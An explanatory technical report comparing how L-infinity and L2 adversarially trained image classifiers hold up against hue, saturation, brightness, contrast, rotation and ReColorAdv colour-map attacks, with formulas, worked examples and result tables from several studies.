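# How L-infinity and L2 adversarially trained image classifiers perform under colour, texture and attribute attacks

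## What Lp adversarial training protects against, and how accuracy under attack is measured

Adversarial training is a way of building image classifiers that still label a picture correctly after someone has altered it to cause a mistake. It usually covers small alterations, in which no pixel value moves by more than a few brightness levels or the combined change to all the pixels stays within a fixed length. An attacker can also turn a red car orange, give a dog's coat another texture or add glasses to a face. These changes move the pixel values much further, but people still name the object correctly. Researchers have to test how well adversarially trained classifiers resist such changes, and the results depend a good deal on how they measure resistance.

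### Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier maps the pixel values of a picture to one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A colour image enters the network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store the same numbers as whole levels from 0 to 255, so researchers write small changes as fractions of 255, such as 8/255 for a change of eight levels.

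An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that it stays similar to the original while the model's prediction changes. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as evasion: the attacker works on a finished model and leaves its training data alone. "Similar" needs a definition, and a threat model supplies one by listing the changes the attacker may make. In the commonest kind, which Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, call additive, the attacker adds a separate number δᵢ to each pixel value xᵢ, and the size of the whole list δ must stay below a limit ε. Two measures of size dominate:

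$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every value in the image independently by up to ε, so ε has to be small or the noise could obscure the picture. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them.

L-infinity and L2 are both Lp norms, so this report calls a classifier adversarially trained with either norm an "Lp-trained model". A "standard model" is trained only on clean images.

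### Training against the worst case: the Madry objective and PGD

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a number that grows as the prediction for image x moves away from the true label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

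Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those with an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255. The inner maximum represents the attack, which looks for the perturbation in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. If the inner maximum is low for an image, no perturbation in S can fool the model on that image. This guarantee is the appeal of the formulation, but it covers only perturbations in S. Mądry and colleagues worked with the L-infinity ball and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research.

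The inner maximum is infeasible to compute exactly for a deep network, so both training and testing approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity limit, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
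3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back: reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Leaving out the clipping to valid pixel values, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

with Π for the projection. Under an L2 limit the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε.

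The number of steps varies with the purpose. For testing CIFAR-10 models, *Auto-ART* (2026) uses a limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 100 iterations. Training has to use fewer steps because each one requires another pass through the network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used one step in a long first stage and three in a short second stage. They cite estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

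To test whether PGD gets close enough to the true maximum loss to stand in for it, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Neither the experiment nor the conjecture applies to changes outside the ball S.

### TRADES

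Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, the second standard training method, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an allowed change can make the model misclassify them.

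Their toy example shows why natural error and error under attack can diverge. The data lie on a line, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its error under attack is also 50%.

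TRADES gives each part its own term. For two classes, with labels Y of +1 or −1, a score f(X) whose sign is the prediction, and a smooth loss φ, the objective is

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big) \Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the prediction between X and a nearby image X′. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. In the stripes example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a λ near zero leads to the constant classifier. For more than two classes, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) adds the term β·KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)) to the ordinary loss, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of class probabilities differs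 from another. A few PGD steps find an x′ that makes this term large. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

The Madry objective compares the model's prediction on the attacked image with the true label, while the TRADES penalty compares it with the model's prediction on the clean image. Both allow changes within the same small ball.

### Datasets and standard bounds

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes. The usual version of ImageNet, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, which networks typically process at 224 by 224 pixels. Some papers, such as *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), save computation by using ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. Because the subset has fewer classes, accuracies on it are not comparable with those on the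 full dataset.

The bounds are now conventional. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where 1 is also common. Wang and colleagues used an L2 limit of 2 on ImageNet.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses the term this way, with all evaluation points in the denominator, so an image that the model got wrong before anyone touched it counts as a failure. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the attack turns into errors, and authors usually count only images that the model classified correctly beforehand. If clean accuracy is A and robust accuracy is R on the same images, then

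$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{A-R}{A} = 1 - \frac{R}{A}$$

If a model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, the attack succeeds on 19.6% of the images the model classifies correctly without an attack. The retained fraction, R/A, is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, here 80.4%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 24.7%, which is higher because it includes images the model already misclassified. Readers need the clean accuracy to calculate robust accuracy from a success rate.

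Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-10, the average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points for L-infinity models and 3.5 for L2 models. On ImageNet, it was 8.5 points. An Lp-trained model therefore starts a colour or texture test with lower accuracy, on average, than a comparable standard model.

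Accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and optimises the change on the model itself. In a transferred attack, the attacker optimises the change on a different model and then applies it to the target. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transferred ones. High accuracy under transferred attacks does not by itself show that a model is robust, because the attacks may have failed only because they were fitted to another network's weaknesses.

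When an experiment runs several attacks separately, union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every one of them. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues used five attacks: L-infinity, L2, a perturbation of the JPEG frequency components, small spatial distortions, and ReColorAdv, which recolours an image with a single colour map. An L-infinity-trained model had a union accuracy of 0.5%, and an L2-trained model had 12.3%. Union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging single attack, and it does not show which attack that was. A combined attack, which applies several kinds of change to the same image, is a different and often harsher test.

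### AutoAttack and the best current figures

AutoAttack is the common benchmark for robustness to Lp-bounded attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four component attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes, and each uses a different loss function. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a defence can't look stronger because someone tuned the attack badly.

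Measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of attack. One fast training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) scores 51.31% on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same 8/255 limit. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger drop for a defence that combined a network's internal layers at several noisy resolutions. Attacks designed specifically for that defence lowered its CIFAR-10 robust accuracy from 62% to 11%. Any robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. NIST counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient.

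*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) has the highest figures on RobustBench in Bunzel's July 2026 survey. The method takes an adversarially trained model and replaces internal feature values close to their average with the average itself, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. For ImageNet, the leaderboard omits a stronger result from Wang and colleagues, who trained a network of about a billion parameters on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0%.

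| Dataset and attack bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Amini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | Amini and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | Amini and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L2 2 | 83.9% | 70.4% | Wang and colleagues |

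The last two rows come from the same network, which was trained only against L-infinity changes. Robustness can evidently extend beyond the changes used in training, at least to another kind of small additive change.

The best models still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, but these errors don't all reflect weakness in the models, because even at 8/255 some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the previous record of 73.71%, includes a test in which people also misclassified many of the attacked images that its best model got wrong.

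### A uniform shift, and other ways to measure change

Brightening an image can exceed the usual L-infinity and L2 limits without confusing anyone. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and adding 0.1 to each makes the picture somewhat brighter. If no value has to be clipped at the maximum of 1, the L-infinity distance from the original is 0.1, or about 25/255, which is three times the usual limit. The L2 distance is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, eleven times the limit of 0.5.

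The largest L2 distance inside the 8/255 ball is (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74, which an attacker reaches by moving every value the full eight levels. An L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker brighten every value equally by only 2.3 levels. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same 0.1 shift has an L2 length of about 39, while the 4/255 ball extends only to about 6.1.

The brightened image therefore lies well outside the ball that Madry training and TRADES search for adversarial examples, and no term in either objective constrains the model's prediction there. An Lp-trained model may still resist the shift, because what it learned inside the ball may also hold further out, but this has to be measured.

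Researchers who work with such large changes need other ways to limit them. One is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance based on the internal activations of a neural network. Both images go through a convolutional network. At each layer the activations at every position are rescaled to length one and divided by the square root of the layer's area, and joining all the layers gives one long vector φ(x). The distance is then

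$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The original LPIPS also uses weights learned from human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out. In their study with online participants, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across seven kinds of attack. LPIPS values depend on the network that computes φ, so limits from papers using different networks are not directly comparable.

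An attacker can also alter colour in coordinates other than red, green and blue (RGB). Laidlaw and Feizi point out that distances in RGB correspond only weakly to the differences people see. RGB also mixes brightness with colour. CIELUV separates the two, with L for brightness and U and V together for hue and colourfulness, and equal distances in it correspond roughly to equal visible differences. CIELAB was designed to do the same, with L for lightness, one axis from green to red and another from blue to yellow.

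HSV is a simpler colour space. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is the largest of the three RGB channels. HSV suits an attacker who wants to change one of these properties across the whole image, but its distances do not match perceived differences in colour. Laidlaw and Feizi also found the conversion from RGB hard to differentiate, which is a drawback for gradient-based attacks.

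## Shifting hue, saturation and brightness across the whole image

The simplest way to recolour an image is to change every pixel's colour by the same amount. In HSV coordinates, this takes one number to rotate all the hues around the colour wheel and another to make all the colours stronger or paler. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, built an attack from these two numbers and cut the accuracy of a Madry-trained CIFAR-10 network to 8.4%. When Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate the hue by any angle, a Madry-trained network kept 70.8% accuracy. The two networks had almost the same clean accuracy. The gap probably comes from the range of shifts each team searched and how thoroughly they searched it, though no experiment has isolated either factor.

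### A random search over two numbers

Hosseini and Poovendran wanted images that a person would label as before and a classifier would not. They had no formula for human vision, so they relied on what psychologists call shape bias, the tendency to name objects by their shape more than by their colour. Their attack leaves the value channel alone, because it carries much of the visible structure, and changes hue and saturation. Separate changes to each pixel would have produced visible noise, so all pixels share one hue shift δ_H and one saturation shift δ_S. With both channels on a scale from 0 to 1, and F(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, the problem is

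$$\min |\delta_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} x^*_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1 \\ x^*_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1) \\ x^*_V = x_V \\ F(x^*) \neq F(x) \end{cases}$$

A hue pushed past 1 starts again at 0, while a saturation pushed past either end of its scale stops there. The attack looks for a solution by trial and error:

1. Convert the image to HSV.
2. On trial i, counting from 0, draw a hue shift at random from the whole circle.
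3. Draw a saturation shift at random between −i/1000 and i/1000.
4. Apply both shifts to every pixel and leave value as it was.
5. Run the classifier on the result. If the label has changed, stop and return this image. Otherwise go on to the next trial, up to 1,000 in all.

On the first trial the saturation range has zero width, so only the hue changes. By trial 300 the saturation can move by up to 0.3, and the last trials cover almost the full scale, from grey to the strongest colour. Hosseini and Poovendran widen the range slowly to keep the saturation shift small, without minimising it exactly. The attacker needs only the predicted label, not gradients or the network's parameters, but searches on the target model itself, so this is not a transferred attack.

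A brownish-orange pixel with RGB levels (200, 100, 50) has a hue of 20 degrees. Its value, or brightness, is its largest channel, 200. Its saturation is the gap between its largest and smallest channels divided by the largest, 150/200 = 0.75. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees gives (50, 200, 100), a green with the same saturation and value. Red drops by 150 levels, green rises by 100 and blue rises by 50. The L-infinity distance is the largest of these changes, 150/255, which is almost 19 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The L2 distance for this pixel alone is about 0.73, which exceeds the usual limit of 0.5 for the whole image.

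A hue shift leaves the value channel (V) unchanged but can still change how bright a pixel looks. Under the standard luminance weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green, 0.114 for blue), this pixel's luminance rises from about 124 to about 144. A hue shift can therefore somewhat change the pattern of light and dark in an image.

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained fraction |
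|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, standard | 93.6% | 5.7% | 6% |
| Madry-trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% | 10% |
| VGG16 trained on shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% | 77% |

The paper's introduction gives the Madry figure as 8.6%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. Madry training helped very little here. Its 2.7-point advantage over VGG16 is hard to interpret because the two networks differ in architecture and both scores are close to zero.

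More than 14% of images fooled the standard VGG16 on the first trial, which used a random hue and left saturation unchanged. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, it succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on correctly classified images, so an attacker could push a typical image into about three of the nine wrong classes.

The third network was trained on both original and randomly shifted images in every epoch, with hue drawn from the whole circle and saturation shifts from −1 to 1. Its 69.1% accuracy on shifted images shows that a network can learn to tolerate these shifts, though its clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Hosseini and Poovendran warned that it would probably remain vulnerable to other kinds of semantic change.

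They also judged the object recognisable in all their adversarial images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, includes images from this attack.

### A gradient search over several components

Hsiung and colleagues replaced random trials with gradients and added more kinds of change. Their composite attack has six components, and each has its own attack bound:

| Component | What it does | Interval |
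|---|---|---|
| Hue | adds one angle to every pixel's hue | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | multiplies every pixel's saturation by one factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | adds one number to every RGB value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | multiplies every RGB value by one factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | rotates the picture | −10° to 10° |
| L-infinity noise | adds a separate number to each RGB value | 8/255 (CIFAR-10), 4/255 (ImageNet) |

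The contrast component multiplies all values by the same factor, so it also darkens or lightens the whole image. The saturation interval is fairly narrow. A factor of 0.7 changes the orange pixel to (200, 130, 95) and a factor of 1.3 changes it to (200, 70, 5), both still recognisably orange.

Hsiung and colleagues call their search component-wise PGD. It applies the PGD update to each component's own parameter δ_k, which is a single number per image for everything except the noise:

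$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon_k}\Big(\delta_k^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k^t} L(F(A_k(x;\delta_k^t)),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

A_k applies component k to the image, F now gives the class scores, and clipping keeps δ_k inside its interval ε_k. The search starts from a random point in the interval and takes ten steps for each component. The step size is 2.5 times half the interval's width, divided by the number of steps, which gives 45 degrees for hue and 0.075 for the saturation factor.

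When the attack uses several components, it applies each one to the output of the one before. Five components can be ordered in 120 ways and six in 720. Trying every order would be slow, so Hsiung and colleagues learn a good one using a table with a weight for each component at each position.

1. At each position, apply every component to the current image and average the results according to the weights. This produces a blended image.
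2. Compute how the loss on the blended image would change with each weight, and raise the weights that increase it.
3. Rescale the table until every row and every column sums to 1.
4. Convert the table into an actual order, and run the attack in that order.

The attack repeats this for up to five rounds and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. Hsiung and colleagues call this a scheduled order and compare it with random shuffling.

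### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 they tested ResNet-50 and WideResNet-34, a wider type of residual network. These are the robust accuracies under each single attack and under the combined attack with all five components other than noise:

| Model | Clean | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation | All five, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 95.2% | 81.8% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 93.7% | 88.1% | 44.2% |
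| ResNet-50, Madry | 87.0% | 70.8% | 84.8% | 77.0% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 21.3% |
| WideResNet-34, standard | 94.0% | 75.8% | 92.3% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 87.4% | 29.9% |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 84.9% | 65.7% | 82.7% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 77.5% | 8.1% |

The Lp-trained models do worse in every column, and their lower clean accuracy explains only part of the difference. Among images that each model first classified correctly, the hue attack succeeds on 14.4% for the standard ResNet-50 and 19.3% for the Madry model. The gap is wider for brightness, at 3.3% against 11.7%, and for contrast, at 1.6% against 8.4%. On WideResNet-34, the contrast attack succeeds on 2.9% of these images for the standard model and 16.9% for TRADES. Hue shifts are the most damaging single change for all four models, but the standard and Lp-trained models differ more under brightness and contrast changes.

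The components also do far more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. If each independently removed its own share of correct answers, the TRADES model would keep about 40% accuracy under all five, but it keeps 8.1%. One likely reason is that brightness and contrast can push pixel values in the same direction. Multiplying a mid-grey value of 0.5 by 1.3 and then adding 0.2 gives 0.85, which neither component could reach alone.

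Better L-infinity robustness does not bring better robustness to the five-component attack. Adversarial weight perturbation, a training method that also shifts the network's weights in the direction that most increases the loss, gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the comparison (56.2%) but only 7.9% accuracy under the five-component attack. The two kinds of robustness also correlate only weakly across the top RobustBench models.

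The drop in accuracy depends on how much colour helps to identify the class. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the hue attack lowers the TRADES model's accuracy only from 90.3% to 87.3%.

### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet all the models are ResNet-50 networks. Fast-AT is a cheaper form of L-infinity adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation | All five, scheduled |
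|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 68.2% | 20.6% |
| Madry | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 51.0% | 9.0% |
| Fast-AT | 53.8% | 27.8% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 38.6% | 3.6% |

Hue matters more here than on CIFAR-10. It costs the standard model a third of its correct answers and Fast-AT almost half.

The five-component results include rotation, which doesn't change colour. When Hsiung and colleagues added the components one at a time, Fast-AT's accuracy fell from 27.8% under hue alone to 23.9% with saturation added, then 12.7% with rotation, 7.0% with brightness and 3.6% with contrast. Of the four components added to hue, rotation caused the largest drop, so the five-component results understate these models' accuracy under colour and brightness changes alone.

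In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hue of every ImageNet test image by ten fixed angles, including zero, without searching for colours that would mislead the classifier. Their standard ResNet-34 had 73.9% accuracy on clean images and averaged 61.8% across the ten angles. An L-infinity-trained ResNet-34 fell from 66.0% to 50.6%. On greyscale images, the standard network scored 62.4% and the adversarially trained one 49.5%. The adversarially trained network therefore lost a larger share of its clean accuracy in both tests.

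Kihara and colleagues trained the standard network for 120 epochs with RandAugment, a set of random image operations that includes colour changes, and the adversarially trained one for 50 epochs without it. Some of the difference in results may come from the augmentation and training length rather than from the adversarial training.

### Adding L-infinity noise, and the effect of order

The ranking of the models reverses when the attack includes L-infinity noise. Noise alone reduces the standard models to 0% accuracy, so every combination that includes it does too. The Lp-trained models keep a little accuracy. With all six components in scheduled order, the Madry ResNet-50 scores 3.7% and the TRADES model 1.5% on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet the Madry model scores 2.8% and Fast-AT 1.0%.

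Protection against noise declines quickly under smaller combinations of attacks. Under 20 steps of ordinary PGD, the Madry model on CIFAR-10 keeps 53.5% accuracy and the TRADES model 55.8%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Madry, ResNet-50 | TRADES, WideResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation and noise | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| Hue, rotation and noise | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| Brightness, contrast and noise | 19.1% | 10.1% |

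To see whether order matters, Hsiung and colleagues paired the noise with one other component at a time on ImageNet and ran each pair both ways. Noise alone succeeds on 46.3% of the images that the Madry model classifies correctly. The success rates for the pairs were:

| Other component | Applied before the noise | Applied after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
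| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |

The attack is stronger in every case when the noise is added last, plausibly because the attacker then fits the noise to the recoloured image the model receives. If the noise is added first, the later change in colour or angle also alters the noise, which may no longer mislead the model.

The order of the components also matters when the attack doesn't include noise. On CIFAR-10, the Madry model's accuracy is 31.5% when the other five components are applied in random order and 21.3% when they are applied in the scheduled order. For TRADES, the figures are 16.6% and 8.1%. In ten repeated runs of the six-component attack, the scheduled order lowered accuracy significantly more than random order on every model.

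### Training on the shifts themselves

Hsiung and colleagues also replaced the L-infinity ball in the Madry objective with the composite attack and continued training from an L-infinity-trained model. The resulting CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 had 81.2% accuracy under the hue attack, about one point below its clean accuracy of 82.3%, and 66.0% under all five components. On ImageNet, the same method raised accuracy under all five components from 9.0% to 38.9%.

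The trade-off was some loss of L-infinity robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.2% for the Madry model to 38.7%, and on ImageNet it fell from 28.9% to 20.9%.

Training on random shifts gives part of this improvement. Hsiung and colleagues took the TRADES WideResNet-34 and continued ordinary adversarial training on images with random changes to colour, brightness and rotation. The model's accuracy under all five components rose from 8.1% to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% when they trained on the composite attack. All these tests used the same kinds of changes as the training, so they do not show how such models would handle other kinds of recolouring.

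### Why one study finds 8.4% and the other 70.8%

The two figures for Madry-trained models come from quite different procedures:

| | Hosseini and Poovendran | Hsiung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | hue and saturation | hue only |
| Hue range | whole circle | whole circle |
| Saturation range | shifts up to ±1 | none (0.7 to 1.3 in other tests) |
| Search | up to 1,000 random trials | ten gradient steps |
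| Stops at first success | yes | yes |
| Clean accuracy of the model | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 8.4% | 70.8% |

The range of hues cannot explain the gap, since both attacks cover the whole hue circle. Saturation is a more likely explanation, but adding it within the narrow interval would not close the gap. Even with L-infinity noise added to the hue and saturation shifts, Hsiung and colleagues' attack left their Madry model at 30.8% accuracy, well above 8.4%.

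Factors outside the interval from 0.7 to 1.3 seem to matter more. Factors within it lowered the Madry model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.2 points. Removing colour entirely, which the random search can do in its late trials, lowered the accuracy of Kihara and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network on ImageNet by 16.5 points.

The random search also adds to saturation, whereas the composite attack multiplies it. A grey pixel such as (200, 200, 200) has zero saturation, so multiplying by 1.3 leaves it grey. Adding 0.5 gives it a colour, and if the software assigns grey a hue of 0 (red), a hue shift of 120 degrees turns the pixel green, (100, 200, 100). The random search can therefore spread a green or purple tint over white walls, clouds and roads. This may account for much of the gap, but that is an inference from the formulas, because neither team ran both versions on one model.

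There is no standard interval for saturation either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses random factors from 0.1 to 1.9, a range three times as wide as the one Hsiung and colleagues use.

The other main possible explanation is how thoroughly the attack searches. Ten steps of 45 degrees can try at most ten new hues, and a gradient search can settle on a local optimum and miss a more damaging hue elsewhere on the colour wheel. Hsiung and colleagues describe the loss landscape as "highly complex and non-convex". Their ten steps fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 14.4% of correctly classified images, and a single random hue fooled Hosseini and Poovendran's VGG16 on more than 14%. This suggests that the gradient search gained little over one random guess, although the evidence is weak because the networks differ.

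On ImageNet, the search looks more effective than fixed rotations. The nine non-zero rotations in Kihara and colleagues' test reduced their standard network's correct answers by 18% on average, while the ten-step attack succeeded on 34.3% of images for the standard ResNet-50.

One experiment shows that the search procedure can matter a great deal. Hsiung and colleagues attacked the same Madry model with the same five intervals, but optimised all the parameters at once instead of one after another. The attack's success rate fell from 75.5% to 46.3%. They also found component-wise PGD stronger than a grid search over all five parameters, where a fine grid takes a great deal of compute. A fine grid over hue alone would take little compute and would show how far 70.8% lies above the true worst case.

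Hosseini and Poovendran plotted success against the number of trials, but the saturation range widens with every trial, so a late success may come from the extra attempts or from the stronger change. Running 1,000 trials with saturation held between 0.7 and 1.3 would separate the two explanations.

An ordinary coding error is unlikely to explain the high figures. The code repository *semantic adversarial examples*, an independent reimplementation of the single attacks, produced 81.65% under the hue attack on a standard ResNet-50, close to the published 81.8%. It also shows five successful saturation attacks, two of which use a factor of exactly 0.7, the bottom of the interval. This fits the idea that the attack would succeed on more images if the interval were wider.

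How the two studies treat hues that pass the end of the scale is a possible but doubtful factor. Hosseini and Poovendran wrap them around, so turning a hue of 300 degrees by 120 gives 60, which is yellow. Hsiung and colleagues' written formula clips the result at 360 degrees, which is red. Clipping would turn many different colours into the same red and make some recolourings impossible. However, *Composite-Adv*, the code by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues for their paper, requires the image-processing library Kornia, whose hue function wraps. If the attack uses that function, the two studies treat hue the same way. No one has reported a test of wrapping against clipping.

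Both attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, but this rule accounts for little of their success. Hsiung and colleagues found that turning it off lowered the attacks' success rate by only about 2 percentage points.

Architecture has a larger effect, but it is still small next to a gap of 62 points. Under the hue attack, the standard ResNet-50 scores 6 points higher than the standard WideResNet-34. The Madry ResNet-50 scores 5 points higher than the TRADES WideResNet-34, though these two models also differ in training method. The random search brought VGG16 and the Madry model, two very different networks, to within 3 points of each other.

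## Recolouring with one bounded colour map: ReColorAdv

ReColorAdv, the attack that Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in 2019, can move reds in one direction and greens in another, but only by a small amount. A whole-image hue shift moves every colour in the same way and can move it much further. This difference reverses the ranking of standard and adversarially trained models. Under the hue rotation of Hsiung and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 kept more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than a Madry-trained one. Under ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and colleagues measured 0.4% accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 and 54.5% for an L-infinity-trained one.

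### The functional threat model

An additive attack chooses a separate change for each pixel. In what Laidlaw and Feizi call a functional threat model, the attacker chooses one function f and applies it to all of them:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

For images, each xᵢ is the colour of one pixel and f is a colour map, so two pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour. The edges and shading of objects mostly survive, so Laidlaw and Feizi expect people to tolerate larger changes from a colour map than from separate changes to each pixel, which soon look like noise.

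The hue and saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran is a special case, and so is inverting an image with f(x) = 1 − x. Laidlaw and Feizi object that such attacks produce green skies and purple grass, and they restrict f in two ways to avoid this. The first restriction limits how far any colour can move:

$$|f(x_i) - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The second requires similar colours to move in similar ways. For any two colours within a distance r of each other,

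$$\big\|\,(f(x_i)-x_i) - (f(x_j)-x_j)\,\big\| \le \epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$$

Without the second condition, a map could lighten one shade of blue and darken a similar one, which would make a clear sky blotchy. Laidlaw and Feizi also considered a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far apart f can send two nearby colours. They rejected it because it allows f to map every colour to the same one, which would erase the picture.

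### How ReColorAdv builds the map

ReColorAdv stores the map as a three-dimensional grid of colours. The attacker sets the new colour at each grid point directly. ReColorAdv maps every other colour by trilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the new colours at the eight corners of the surrounding grid cube, with nearer corners counting more.

Suppose a one-dimensional map raises the grey value 0.25 by 0.10 and the grey value 0.50 by 0.02. A pixel at 0.30 is a fifth of the way from the first to the second, so it rises by 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084. An average of several shifts can't exceed the largest of them, so a limit that holds at the grid points also holds for every colour in between.

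| Setting | RGB version | CIELUV version |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per channel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| The same limit in ordinary units | 25 of 255 levels | 6 for L, 12 for U and V |
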